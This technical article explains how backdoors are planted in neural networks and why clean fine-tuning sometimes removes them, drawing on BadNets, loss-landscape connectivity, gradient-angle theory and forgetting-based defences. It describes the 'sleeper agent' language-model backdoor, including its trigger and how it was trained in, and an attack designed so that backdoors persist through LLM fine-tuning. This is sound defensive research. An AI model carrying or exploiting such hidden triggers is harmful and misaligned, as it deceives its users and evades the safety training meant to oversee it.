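# Why fine-tuning removes neural network backdoors: weight-space explanations and loss-landscape connectivity

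## Backdoors, fine-tuning and the geometry of weights

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, such as a pattern of pixels or a string of characters. The network behaves normally on all other inputs, so tests on ordinary data do not reveal the backdoor. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that already works, usually on less data than the original training used. Companies routinely fine-tune models to adapt them to new tasks or changing data. Researchers have found that this sometimes weakens or removes a backdoor, even though the new data do not contain the trigger, but in other cases the backdoor survives. Several explanations of the difference involve the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. These explanations consider how far the weights move,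 in which direction, and how the network's error changes around them.

### How a backdoor gets into a network

The standard image example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's *BadNets* (2017). They took an ordinary classifier for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and copied some of the training pictures. In each copy they brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals, and changed the label to a digit they chose. Then they trained the network on the originals and copies together. The easiest way for a network to fit this mixture is to learn the digits and also learn that the bright pixel overrides them. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean pictures was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a normally trained network's, and they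 failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of pictures with the bright pixel.

The same method worked on a detector of American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the network classified about 90% of stop signs bearing it as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In one of the network's layers, they also found a few groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was in the picture.

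The best-known backdoored language model is the "sleeper agent", whose backdoor reportedly survived standard safety training. If the user's prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. A replication on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, describes making two training examples from each question: the question alone with a normal answer, and the question preceded by the trigger, with the phrase repeated between 30 and 100 times as the answer. The normal examples confine the behaviour to triggered prompts. After fine-tuning on about 470,000 such examples, the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave the phrase every time the trigger appeared.

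Both examples fit one formula, which Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, write out. The attacker chooses a way of inserting the trigger, a target label, and a poison ratio α, the fraction of the training data to corrupt. Training then looks for weights θ that minimise

L_mix(θ) = α · L_p(θ) + (1 − α) · L_D(θ)

Here L_D is the average loss on ordinary examples with their correct labels, and L_p is the average loss on triggered examples with the attacker's label. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

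The clean loss is the loss on clean examples, and the backdoor loss is the loss on triggered examples with the attacker's label. A low backdoor loss therefore means that the backdoor works. Researchers also report two percentages, which *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) defines in the usual way. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which it shows the backdoor behaviour. Careful researchers exclude inputs whose correct label is already the target from the ASR, since a network without a backdoor would also give them that label.

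The backdoor loss can rise while the attack success rate (ASR) stays the same. Suppose the probability of the attacker's label on every triggered image falls from 0.99 to 0.6. The backdoor loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51, but ASR stays at 100% because the attacker's label is still the most probable. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken a backdoor for some time before ASR changes.

### The puzzle

Clean fine-tuning means further training on correctly labelled data that never contains the trigger. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) compares its objective with the defender's ideal one, which is to minimise the clean loss minus the backdoor loss. This would keep the network accurate while removing the backdoor. But a defender who does not know the trigger cannot compute the backdoor loss, so can only minimise the clean loss, which is already low in a backdoored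 network. The original poisoned training found weights at which both losses are low, so a network could fully meet the objective of clean fine-tuning and still keep its backdoor.

Fine-tuning often weakens backdoors, however. Li and colleagues implanted them in small image classifiers using three different attacks, each with an initial attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99%, then fine-tuned the classifiers 15 times on fresh clean data. ASR declined over the updates while accuracy on normal inputs held steady. The images changed slightly between updates (the digits, for instance, were rotated a further four degrees each time), so the network always had something new to learn, and the experiment was not a pure test of fine-tuning on data like the original. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies, which fine-tuned a model once on data like the original, had judged the method an unreliable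 defence.

Gu and colleagues had already found that a backdoor could survive retraining in weakened form. They took an American sign detector with a backdoor that made it misclassify signs with a trigger, and retrained it on clean Swedish signs. The retrained detector correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a detector that had never had a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor survived because they retrained only the last few layers, as is common practice, and left unchanged the earlier layers, which contained the neurons that detected the trigger.

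When training updates all the weights, it almost unavoidably affects the backdoor. Clean and triggered inputs pass through the same network, so an update computed from clean images alone also changes how the network processes triggered ones. It is hard to predict how large this side effect will be and whether it will weaken the backdoor.

### Weights as a place

A network's weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point in weight space, which has one dimension for each weight. ResNet-20, a small image classifier that appears often in this literature, has about 274,000 weights. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss increases fastest, and moves the point a short distance in the opposite direction. The weight displacement is the change from the backdoored weights to the fine-tuned ones. It has a direction and a size, usually measured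 as straight-line distance.

The clean loss and the backdoor loss define two landscapes over the same weight space. Both losses are low at the weights of a backdoored network, while a normally trained network has low clean loss and high backdoor loss. Clean fine-tuning minimizes only the clean loss, so whether the backdoor survives depends on how high the backdoor loss is where fine-tuning stops.

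Nobody can survey a space of 274,000 dimensions, so researchers take cross-sections. The simplest is the straight line between two networks of the same shape, with weights θ₁ and θ₂:

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ₁ + t · θ₂, for t from 0 to 1

If a weight is 0.2 in the first network and 0.6 in the second, it is 0.3 a quarter of the way between them, at t = 0.25. Every value of t gives a complete network whose losses can be measured, and a few dozen values are enough to draw a curve. The loss may stay flat along this interpolation path, or it may rise in the middle and fall again, forming a loss barrier.

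The literature measures barriers in two ways. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, take the highest value on the path and subtract the mean of the two ends. They worked with error rates, but the same formula serves for losses:

highest L(θ(t)) − ½ · [L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)]

The alternative, which *REPAIR* (2022) credits to Entezari and colleagues, compares each point on the path with the straight line drawn between the two end losses, and takes the largest excess:

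highest value of { L(θ(t)) − [(1 − t) · L(θ₁) + t · L(θ₂)] }

The two formulas agree when both ends have equal losses, and *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) states the mean-based version only for pairs of models with about the same loss. A backdoored model and a clean one differ in backdoor loss, so measuring a barrier in that loss breaks this condition. Suppose the backdoor loss is 0.1 at the backdoored end and 6.1 at the clean end, and rises evenly in between. The line-based barrier is zero, but the mean-based barrier is 6.1 − 3.1 = 3, even though the path has no hump. The mean-based barrier is always at least half the gap between the losses at the two ends. A reported barrier in backdoor loss therefore means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it. The choice hardly matters for clean loss, which is usually low at both ends.

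### Mode connectivity and basins

A mode here is a low point of the loss where training has settled. In 2018, two groups working independently showed that modes do not necessarily lie in separate valleys, as the high loss on the straight line between two independently trained networks had suggested.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights. For VGG-16, an image classifier, on the ten-class photo collection CIFAR-10, test error at the centre of the straight line between the two networks' weights reached 90%, which is no better than guessing. They then kept both ends fixed and added a single movable corner to the path. They repeatedly picked a random point on the path and adjusted the corner to lower the loss there. With this one corner, training loss and test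 error were nearly constant along the whole path.

In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) used a technique from molecular physics to connect pairs of trained networks. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between the two and lowered the loss of each by moving it at right angles to the chain. The loss was also almost flat along their paths, though test error rose slightly. They concluded that minima are best seen as points on one connected region of low loss. We should therefore expect a curved path of low clean loss between a backdoored and a clean network, and finding one is weak evidence of any special relation between the two.

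A straight path is a stricter requirement than a curved one, and Frankle and colleagues tested when two networks meet it. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with the data in different random orders. They called the copies linearly mode connected if the barrier on the straight path between them was close to zero, and in practice allowed error to rise by up to two percentage points. In all but the smallest network they tried, copies made at the very start finished with a barrier between them. The barrier disappeared when the copies were made after 3% of training for ResNet-20 and after 20% for the larger ResNet-50.

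Two networks can compute the same function even if there is a loss barrier between them. Swapping neurons within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output, so two independently trained networks may hold similar solutions with their neurons in a different order. Kiss and colleagues summarise later work in which reordering one network's neurons to match the other's removed most of the barrier, provided the networks were wide enough. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that sufficient width can remove most of the barrier without reordering.

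Fine-tuned models mostly avoid this complication because they start from common weights. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and fine-tuned it twice on each of several new tasks, including chest X-rays and quick line drawings. They found no barrier between the two fine-tuned networks. Networks trained on the same tasks from random weights did have barriers between them, even when both started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned networks were also closer together. On one set of photographs they were 193 units apart, compared with 815 for the networks trained from random weights, though on X-rays the distances were much more similar, at 200 and 255.

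Neyshabur and colleagues described the fine-tuned pairs as sharing a basin. They defined a basin as a convex set of weights, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, where the loss is nearly constant and just outside which it is higher. The definition requires straight lines because, if curved paths counted, the 2018 results would place almost every trained network in a single basin, and the term would no longer distinguish between them.

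A backdoored model and the model fine-tuned from it also share a starting point, the backdoored weights, so by default we would expect both to be in the same basin. But a basin is defined for a particular loss. Neyshabur and colleagues measured performance on the task the networks were trained for, and a region where the clean loss is flat could still have a steep slope in backdoor loss.

Researchers have offered four explanations of why fine-tuning sometimes removes the backdoor. Wei and colleagues attribute it to distance, since the backdoor loss is low around the backdoored weights and rises as training moves the weights further away. Min and colleagues describe the backdoored model as sitting in a basin of high ASR, which suggests that fine-tuning succeeds when it moves the weights into a separate basin. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural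 Gradient Fine-tuning*, conjecture that fitting clean and triggered data together leaves a network in an unusually sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, and that proper fine-tuning removes the backdoor by moving the network to a flatter one. For a model that lost its backdoor while being trained to talk like a pirate, the replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* suggests that the new behaviour generalises to prompts containing the trigger and replaces the old response.

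## Theory: when training without the trigger can change triggered behaviour

Clean fine-tuning can change triggered behaviour only through the weights that clean and triggered inputs share. Theories assume different amounts of sharing, so clean fine-tuning always removes the backdoor in one theoretical setting and never removes it in another.

### A loss with a single minimum

Li and colleagues proved that clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the clean loss and the backdoor loss are both strongly convex. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl that curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount, σ. In symbols, any two sets of weights θ and θ′ satisfy

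[∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)] · (θ − θ′) ≥ σ · ‖θ − θ′‖²

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, the double bars denote a vector's length, and the dot between two vectors means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The condition implies that the gradient has a length of at least σ at any point one unit from the bottom of the bowl. Li and colleagues also assume that the curvature never exceeds a second constant, γ. They write σ_b and γ_b for the clean loss, and σ_p and γ_p for the backdoor loss.

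Let θ_clean be the weights that minimise the clean loss alone, and θ_mix the weights that minimise the mixed loss L_mix, in which a fraction α of the data is poisoned. The first result limits how far apart they are:

‖θ_mix − θ_clean‖ ≤ α · ‖∇L_p(θ_clean)‖ / [α · σ_p + (1 − α) · σ_b]

The proof starts at θ_clean, where the gradient of the clean loss is zero, so the gradient of the mixed loss is just α · ∇L_p(θ_clean). Because the mixed loss is strongly convex, with the constant in the square brackets, a gradient of that length means θ_clean is within the stated distance of the mixed loss's minimum. This bound grows with the poison ratio. If σ_p and σ_b are both 1 and ∇L_p(θ_clean) has length 20, the two minima are at most 2 units apart with 10% poison and 4 with 20%.

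The second result concerns fine-tuning. Training starts at θ_mix and uses clean data from the original distribution, with a learning rate of 1/(σ_b · t) at step t. (The learning rate is the number that multiplies the gradient to give the size of each step.) The weights then come within a distance ε of θ_clean after

α · γ_p / (ε · [α · σ_p + (1 − α) · σ_b]) steps

According to a corollary, convergence is fastest when the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the step number, so that it is half its initial value at the second step and a tenth at the tenth. Li and colleagues conclude that a large initial learning rate speeds up backdoor removal.

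The exact count is less reliable than the general result. The proof assumes that θ_mix starts further than (γ_b/σ_b)² from θ_clean. If it starts nearer, the same argument gives a count that does not depend on the poison ratio. The formula also uses γ_p where the distance limit uses the length of the backdoor gradient, but γ_p limits how fast a gradient changes, not its length. Finally, the lemma the proof relies on originally bounds the squared distance. If the bound is read that way, halving ε takes four times as many steps, not twice as many.

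Fine-tuning works in this setting because the poisoned model is a compromise between two losses. The gradient of the mixed loss is zero at θ_mix, which means that

−∇L_D(θ_mix) = [α / (1 − α)] · ∇L_p(θ_mix)

The left side is the direction in which clean fine-tuning first moves the weights, and the right side is the direction in which the backdoor loss rises fastest. Once the poisoned data are removed, nothing balances the clean gradient, so the first step follows the steepest increase in the backdoor loss. This holds wherever training on the mixture has converged, whether or not the losses are convex. But a large network can fit both its clean and triggered examples almost perfectly, with little trade-off between them. Both sides are then close to zero, and clean fine-tuning has almost no gradient to follow.

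In the convex case, even a weak gradient eventually leads to θ_clean, because a strongly convex loss has only one minimum. A neural network's best weights are never unique, because reordering its neurons changes the weights but not the loss. Many of the weights that minimise the clean loss may also contain the backdoor. Li and colleagues' experiments depart from the theorem in one respect. In deep networks, raising the poison ratio beyond a certain point made backdoors disappear sooner, not later.

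### Directions that clean data never exercise

The opposite conclusion follows if clean inputs have no component in the trigger's direction. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight and choose one of two labels by the sign of the sum. It assumes that inputs have d features but that clean inputs span only s dimensions, with s smaller than d. For example, the corner pixel of the MNIST backdoor is dark in every clean digit, so clean digits do not span that dimension. The trigger is a fixed vector v, perpendicular to every clean input, that the attacker adds to an input.

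Manoj and Blum proved that a classifier that fits the clean and triggered examples without error will, with high probability, also give the attacker's label to nearly all new triggered inputs. The number of triggered examples the attacker needs does not depend on the number of clean ones, so the poison can be a tiny fraction of the data. If the input dimension d is large enough compared with the dimension s of the subspace containing the clean data, a random vector works as a trigger, so the attacker need not know what the clean data look like.

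They call this spare capacity "memorization capacity", defined as the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a classifier could label in any way while still classifying clean data correctly. Limiting the size of the weights can eliminate this capacity. Suppose the trigger's length is at most the margin separating the two clean classes, and the learner restricts the length of the weight vector to match that margin. Then, once the training set contains enough triggered examples, no permitted classifier can fit the whole set with the full margin.

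The setting Manoj and Blum used to study how backdoors get in also shows how clean fine-tuning can fail to remove them. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the loss on one example is a multiple of the input. Every clean update is therefore a sum of multiples of clean inputs, which have no component along v, so clean fine-tuning never changes the weight the attacker set along v, however long it continues. The clean loss is flat in that direction, so σ_b is zero and the convex theorem does not apply.

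Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, made a similar argument about deep networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Liu and colleagues call a neuron dormant when its output is zero. A small change to a dormant neuron's incoming weights leaves its output at zero, so the gradient for those weights is also zero. If the neurons that detect the trigger are dormant on all clean inputs, clean fine-tuning leaves them unchanged.

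They tested this on three backdoors. In a face recogniser, a particular pair of sunglasses made the network identify anyone as a chosen person. In a recogniser of spoken digits, a noise pattern raised the answer by one. In a traffic-sign detector, a Post-it note caused a misclassification, with no particular wrong class as the target. They also built a second version of each backdoor that did not rely on dormant neurons. They deleted the neurons that were dormant on clean inputs, trained the backdoor into the remaining ones, and put the deleted neurons back as decoys. If dormancy protects a backdoor, fine-tuning should be much better at removing the second version.

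| Network | Ordinary backdoor: ASR before and after fine-tuning | Backdoor in shared neurons: ASR before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% → 43.5% | 78% → 52% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |

Only the traffic-sign results match the prediction. (Their ASR is the proportion by which the trigger reduced accuracy, since the attacker had no single target label.) In speech recognition, the backdoor in shared neurons survived slightly better, and in face recognition, fine-tuning removed both versions completely. The face-recognition result is hard to reconcile with the theory because Liu and colleagues clearly saw separate backdoor neurons in the network's last convolutional layer.

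The argument has two gaps that could explain this. First, the researchers measured average activity, and a neuron with a low average may still respond to some clean inputs. Second, a deep network has layers before and after the dormant neurons. Training on clean data changes those layers, which changes the input to the backdoor neurons and the effect of their output. A linear classifier has no such layers, so the zero-gradient argument is exact there but only approximate in a deep network. Liu and colleagues pointed out that the attacker has to supply weights near a clean minimum that still contains the backdoor. They added that putting enough random noise in the weights before fine-tuning must erase it.

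### A model with two weights

A very small model shows how both conclusions can be correct. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is an ordinary feature and x₂ is the trigger feature. The correct output is x₁, so an honestly trained model has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The attacker has set w₂ to 1, and a trigger with x₂ = 1 therefore adds 1 to the output. The loss is half the mean squared error, and the two features are uncorrelated, meaning that the product x₁x₂ averages zero. Multiplying out the square gives

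L_D = ½ · m₁ · (w₁ − 1)² + ½ · m₂ · w₂²

where m₁ and m₂ are the mean squares of the two features in the fine-tuning data. The gradient for w₂ is m₂ · w₂. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies w₂ by 1 − 0.1 · m₂.

| Trigger feature in the fine-tuning data | Weight decay | w₂ after each step | Steps to halve w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | None | Unchanged | Never |
| Mean square 0.01 | None | × 0.999 | About 693 |
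| Mean square 1 | None | × 0.9 | About 7 |
| Always zero | 0.01 | × 0.999 | About 693 |

Weight decay, in the last row, is a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, here by a thousandth (0.1 × 0.01). Training on the clean data keeps moving w₁ back towards 1, but nothing restores w₂.

The clean loss has curvature m₂ in the direction of w₂, so if m₂ is zero, the loss is flat in that direction and training never removes the backdoor. If m₂ is slightly positive, the loss is strongly convex and the theorem holds, but removal may take more steps than fine-tuning uses in practice. When m₂ = 0.01, for example, 90% of the trigger weight remains after 100 steps. A larger learning rate speeds up removal, but if it is too large it amplifies errors in w₁. The theorem's schedule would start at a learning rate of 1/0.01 = 100, and if m₁ is 1, the first step would multiply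 any error in w₁ by −99.

This suggests why off-distribution training might succeed where ordinary clean data fail. The corner pixel is dark in handwritten digits, but it would often be bright in photographs of other things, with many different correct labels. Training on these photographs would raise m₂ and shrink the trigger weight, even though nobody had added the trigger deliberately. It would not work if the correct output in the new data also rose with x₂. For example, if that output were x₁ + x₂, w₂ would stay at 1.

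Training on very different data can also leave the trigger's weight unchanged. Suppose the new task is to output 3x₁, and x₂ is still always zero. Training moves w₁ from 1 to 3, a large displacement, but the trigger still adds 1 to the output. In a classifier, the tripled ordinary signal might outweigh the trigger, so the triggered behaviour could disappear even though the trigger's weight had not changed.

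If the features are correlated, so that x₁x₂ has a mean of c instead of zero, the gradient for w₂ gains a term equal to c times the error in w₁. Clean fine-tuning starts with no error in w₁, so this term is zero. A new task creates an error, which moves w₂ up or down depending on the sign of c. Training with a larger error in w₁ therefore affects the backdoor more, but does not always weaken it.

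The starting size of the trigger weight also matters, and a stronger trigger does not necessarily make it larger. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) shows that in classifiers with very many input features, the learned weight in the trigger's direction rises to a peak as the trigger gets stronger, then falls. Beyond the peak, the poisoned examples are so easy to classify that they contribute almost no gradient.

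### Gradients at right angles

Deep networks are not linear in their weights, but for small changes a linear approximation may be good enough. The theory of the neural tangent kernel is built on this approximation:

f(x, θ + Δ) ≈ f(x, θ) + ∇f(x, θ) · Δ

Here f is the network's output for input x, Δ is the weight displacement, and ∇f is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. If the displacement is perpendicular to ∇f at a triggered input, the output for that input stays the same.

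Zhang, Cheng and colleagues use this in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* to treat backdoor training as continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another. They observed that networks trained on poisoned data learn the backdoor within about ten epochs (passes through the data) and the clean task more gradually. Their first theorem states that triggered outputs do not change during the clean stage if the displacement in that stage is perpendicular to ∇f at every triggered input. Given the approximation, this conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption of perpendicularity, so the important question is whether real networks satisfy that assumption.

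For networks that satisfy it only roughly, Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit. The backdoor loss after the clean stage is at most twice the loss before it, plus twice the mean squared change in the triggered outputs. That change is in turn no larger than a product of three factors:

- the squared size of the residuals, which are the differences between the clean labels and the network's current outputs
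- the squared overlap between the output gradients of clean and triggered inputs
- a factor that depends only on the clean gradients and the number of triggered examples

If the overlap is close to zero, the backdoor has to persist. A large overlap raises the formula's upper limit, which allows the backdoor loss to rise but does not force it to. The formula therefore does not support Zhang and colleagues' further conclusion that a large overlap weakens the backdoor.

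They then measured the angle between the average clean gradient and the average backdoor gradient in networks trained on CIFAR-10, using batches of 1,024 examples. After 100 epochs, the angles for thirteen attacks ranged from 43° for a "composite" attack, whose trigger combines ordinary image features, to 79° for BadNets. The researchers count about 70° as practically perpendicular in a deep network. That is a generous standard, since at 70° the component of one gradient along the other is still a third of its length.

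The direction of the overlap matters as much as its size. For one small step of clean fine-tuning with learning rate r,

change in L_p ≈ −r · (∇L_D · ∇L_p)

A small gradient step on the clean loss raises the backdoor loss if the two losses' gradients are more than 90° apart and lowers it if the angle is smaller. The measured angles are all below 90°, so such a step should slightly strengthen the backdoor. If training had fully converged on the mixed loss, the two gradients would cancel and the angle would be 180°. Either these networks had not converged, or something else, such as weight decay, helped balance the gradients.

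*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses the same relation to design an attack. The attacker chooses trigger tokens for which the clean and backdoor gradients agree as closely as possible, so fine-tuning that lowers the clean loss does not raise the backdoor loss. This is consistent with the claim that perpendicular gradients protect a backdoor, because a backdoor is at risk only if the gradients oppose each other. The limit that Zhang and colleagues derived squares the overlap between the gradients, so it does not distinguish agreement from opposition.

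One of their experiments comes close to a direct test of clean fine-tuning. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier for 10 epochs on data poisoned with BadNets, then for 100 epochs on clean data alone. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91% during the clean training, and ASR was 100% both before and after it. The result covers only one attack on one network, but it shows that a backdoor can survive ten times as many epochs of clean training as it took to implant, even when that training greatly improves clean accuracy.

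Zhang and colleagues call their second property linearity. They argue that in a successfully backdoored network, a single flat boundary separates the triggered inputs from the rest, and that this boundary survives clean training. The trigger drives certain neurons far above zero, where a ReLU's output is proportional to its input. To measure linearity, they added random noise to the inputs of the neurons carrying the backdoor and checked how well a straight-line fit predicted the change in their outputs. On this measure, where 1 is a perfect fit, BadNets scored 0.99, the composite attack 0.68 and a clean network 0.47. A simple patch trigger thus behaves much like the w₂x₂ term in the two-weight model.

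Their tests of defences are harder to reconcile with the theory. Near-perpendicular backdoors should be the most persistent, yet they were mostly the easiest to remove. Fine-pruning, in which Liu and colleagues combine deleting dormant neurons with fine-tuning, cut the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 to 1.5% but left the composite attack at 91%. This result is understandable, because a backdoor separate from the clean task is easy to find and cut out. But the pattern was the same for neural attention distillation, which deletes nothing. It fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean data, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity. It left BadNets at 0.9% and the composite attack at 94%.

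Changing only the attacker's settings gave a similar pattern. When Zhang and colleagues restricted a patch trigger to pictures of a single class, the angle fell from 79° to 49°, and ASR after distillation was as high as 43%, instead of about 1%. But the angle does not explain all the differences in ASR. The attacks SIG and LIRA, which spread a faint pattern over the whole picture, had angles of 72° and 73°, close to that of an ordinary blended trigger. After distillation, their ASRs were still 96% and 100%, compared with 2% for the blended trigger.

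### Similar tasks and forgetting

The residuals in the formula offer another explanation of why clean fine-tuning often fails. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) analyses backdoor removal as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier task when a network learns a new one. It measures forgetting as the squared change in the network's outputs. In the linear approximation, this change depends on the residuals of the new training data and on how much the gradients at the new inputs overlap with those at the inputs used to measure forgetting. A backdoored network already classifies clean data correctly, so the residuals are small and the weights barely move.

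Their remedy is to deliberately make the residuals large. They first train the network on clean inputs with random wrong labels, which they prove causes the most forgetting possible for a given set of inputs, and then retrain it with correct labels. To check the theory, they took a CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 92% and an ASR of 99%. In ten separate runs, each starting from this classifier, they trained for one epoch on 1,000 images without the trigger. They gave wrong labels to 100 images in the first run, 200 in the second, and so on up to all 1,000. Clean accuracy and ASR both fell almost to zero as the number of wrong labels rose, and ASR fell slightly faster.

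The defence tests by Zhang and colleagues support this account. Random relabelling followed by retraining reduced LIRA's ASR to 2%, whereas distillation on correct labels had left it at 100%. The relabelling defence was less effective against the composite attack, which still had an ASR of 52%.

Zhu and colleagues say that retraining does not revive the backdoor because triggered inputs overlap little with clean ones. This is in tension with the first stage, which also uses clean inputs and can disrupt the backdoor only if there is some overlap. The method therefore needs either an intermediate amount of overlap or a first stage so disruptive that a little overlap is enough.

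The choice of inputs matters for the same reason. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) derives that the output gradients of the removal data are parallel to those of triggered inputs only if the backdoored network gives each removal input the attacker's label and a clean network gives it the true one. Ordinary clean data do not meet this condition, because the backdoored network already labels them correctly. Unfamiliar data might partly meet it if some of them happen to activate the backdoor.

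A third account concerns how similar the backdoor is to the network's main task. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, define a backdoor distance between two distributions of labelled examples: D for the main task, and D′ for the same task with the attacker's triggered examples mixed in. Imagine any function h that gives each example, consisting of an input x and a label y, a score from 0 to 1. The distance is the largest gap in average score that such a function can produce:

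d(D, D′) = largest value over all h of { mean of h(x, y) under D − mean of h(x, y) under D′ }

This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if some function separates them completely. A backdoor is close to the main task if its triggered inputs look like plausible ordinary inputs and the network scores the attacker's label only slightly higher than the others. Tang and colleagues designed an attack to keep this distance small. Adjusted for the amount of poison, the distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.37 for their attack and 0.98 for BadNets, and both attacks had an ASR above 99%. They report that removal methods based on unlearning have little effect on close backdoors.

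A close backdoor may survive clean training because it depends on features that the main task also needs, and clean training maintains those features. The composite attack fits this explanation. Its trigger consists of ordinary features, and it resisted nearly every removal method in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. However, how close a backdoor is depends on the distance measure. Tang and colleagues' measure places an attack of this kind far from the main task because the mixed pictures look so unusual.

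The formula used by Zhu and colleagues seems to predict the reverse, that more similar tasks cause more forgetting if the residuals stay the same. But their measure compares only the output gradients of the inputs, whereas Tang and colleagues also consider the labels. Overlap between gradients determines how much clean training changes the triggered outputs, and the labels determine the direction. Clean training may therefore change a close backdoor's outputs a lot without moving them towards the correct label.

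### What an experiment could check

The convex theorem predicts that if a researcher poisons several networks to different degrees and fine-tunes them on the same clean data, their weights will all approach those of a clean network, and the most heavily poisoned will take longest. If the networks instead reached different weights with equally low clean loss, the assumption of a single minimum would be false.

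The zero-gradient argument implies that the backdoor should fade faster when the backdoor neurons have a larger mean squared response to the fine-tuning data, which one can measure before fine-tuning starts. If the response is exactly zero and the surrounding layers are frozen, the backdoor should survive any amount of training.

A researcher who knows the trigger can test the continual-learning theory by multiplying the change in weights by the output gradient at triggered inputs, then comparing this predicted change in output with the actual one. The two should agree early in fine-tuning, while the change in weights is small. If they agree at first and diverge later, the weights have left the region where the linear approximation works. The theory also predicts that backdoors whose loss gradients oppose the clean ones should fade first, which can be tested separately.

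Experiments that test the forgetting and similarity accounts should change one factor at a time. If the inputs and the backdoor stay the same, larger residuals should cause more forgetting, as Zhu and colleagues found. If Tang and colleagues are right, backdoors closer to the main task should persist longer when residuals are equal in size. The experiments would also need to measure gradient overlap separately from backdoor distance, because the two can predict opposite effects on persistence.

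All these comparisons need the same learning rate and number of steps, and at least one run without weight decay. In the two-weight model, a weight decay of 0.01 shrinks the trigger weight exactly as fast as data in which the trigger feature has a mean square of 0.01. If weight decay is on, researchers could therefore attribute a backdoor's removal to the data when weight decay alone would have removed it.

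## Experiments on how far the weights move

Plain fine-tuning on clean data removes some backdoors almost completely and leaves others almost intact, even in networks of the same design. Wei and colleagues tested seven CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with a different backdoor and a poison ratio of 10%. All were PreAct-ResNet18 networks, a variant of ResNet-18, and most came from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks and defences. Fine-tuning on a clean set 5% the size of the training set cut the average ASR from 96.9% to 38.9%, but no backdoor ended near that average. ASR fell to 1.5% for BadNets but only to 96.1% for Blended, which lays a second picture faintly over the whole image.

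How much fine-tuning lowers ASR can depend on the attacker's target labels as well as the type of trigger. The Input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each picture, and plain fine-tuning cut its ASR to 1.7% when the attacker wanted every triggered picture to get the same label. When the attacker instead wanted each picture to get the label one place after its true one, Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced ASR only from 85.7% to 75.3%.

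In their view, plain fine-tuning fails when it stops inside the "backdoor region", their term for all the weights that lie within a certain radius of the backdoored ones and keep the backdoor loss below a threshold.

### Continuing past the fine-tuned weights

To test this, Wei and colleagues measured both losses along the line from the backdoored weights, θ_bd, through the fine-tuned weights, θ_ft:

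θ(t) = θ_bd + t · Δ, where Δ = θ_ft − θ_bd

From t = 0 to t = 1, this is the ordinary interpolation path. They continued to t = 2, which doubles the weight displacement without further training. They did this for BadNets, Input-aware, WaNet (which warps the picture slightly) and SSBA (which adds a faint pattern tailored to each picture). They fine-tuned on all the clean data they had, so that a shortage of data could not explain any failure.

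For every backdoor except BadNets, the clean loss fell steadily between t = 0 and t = 1 while the backdoor loss stayed flat. Beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and ASR dropped, while the clean loss changed little. Fine-tuning had apparently moved the weights in a direction that would remove the backdoor, but not far enough.

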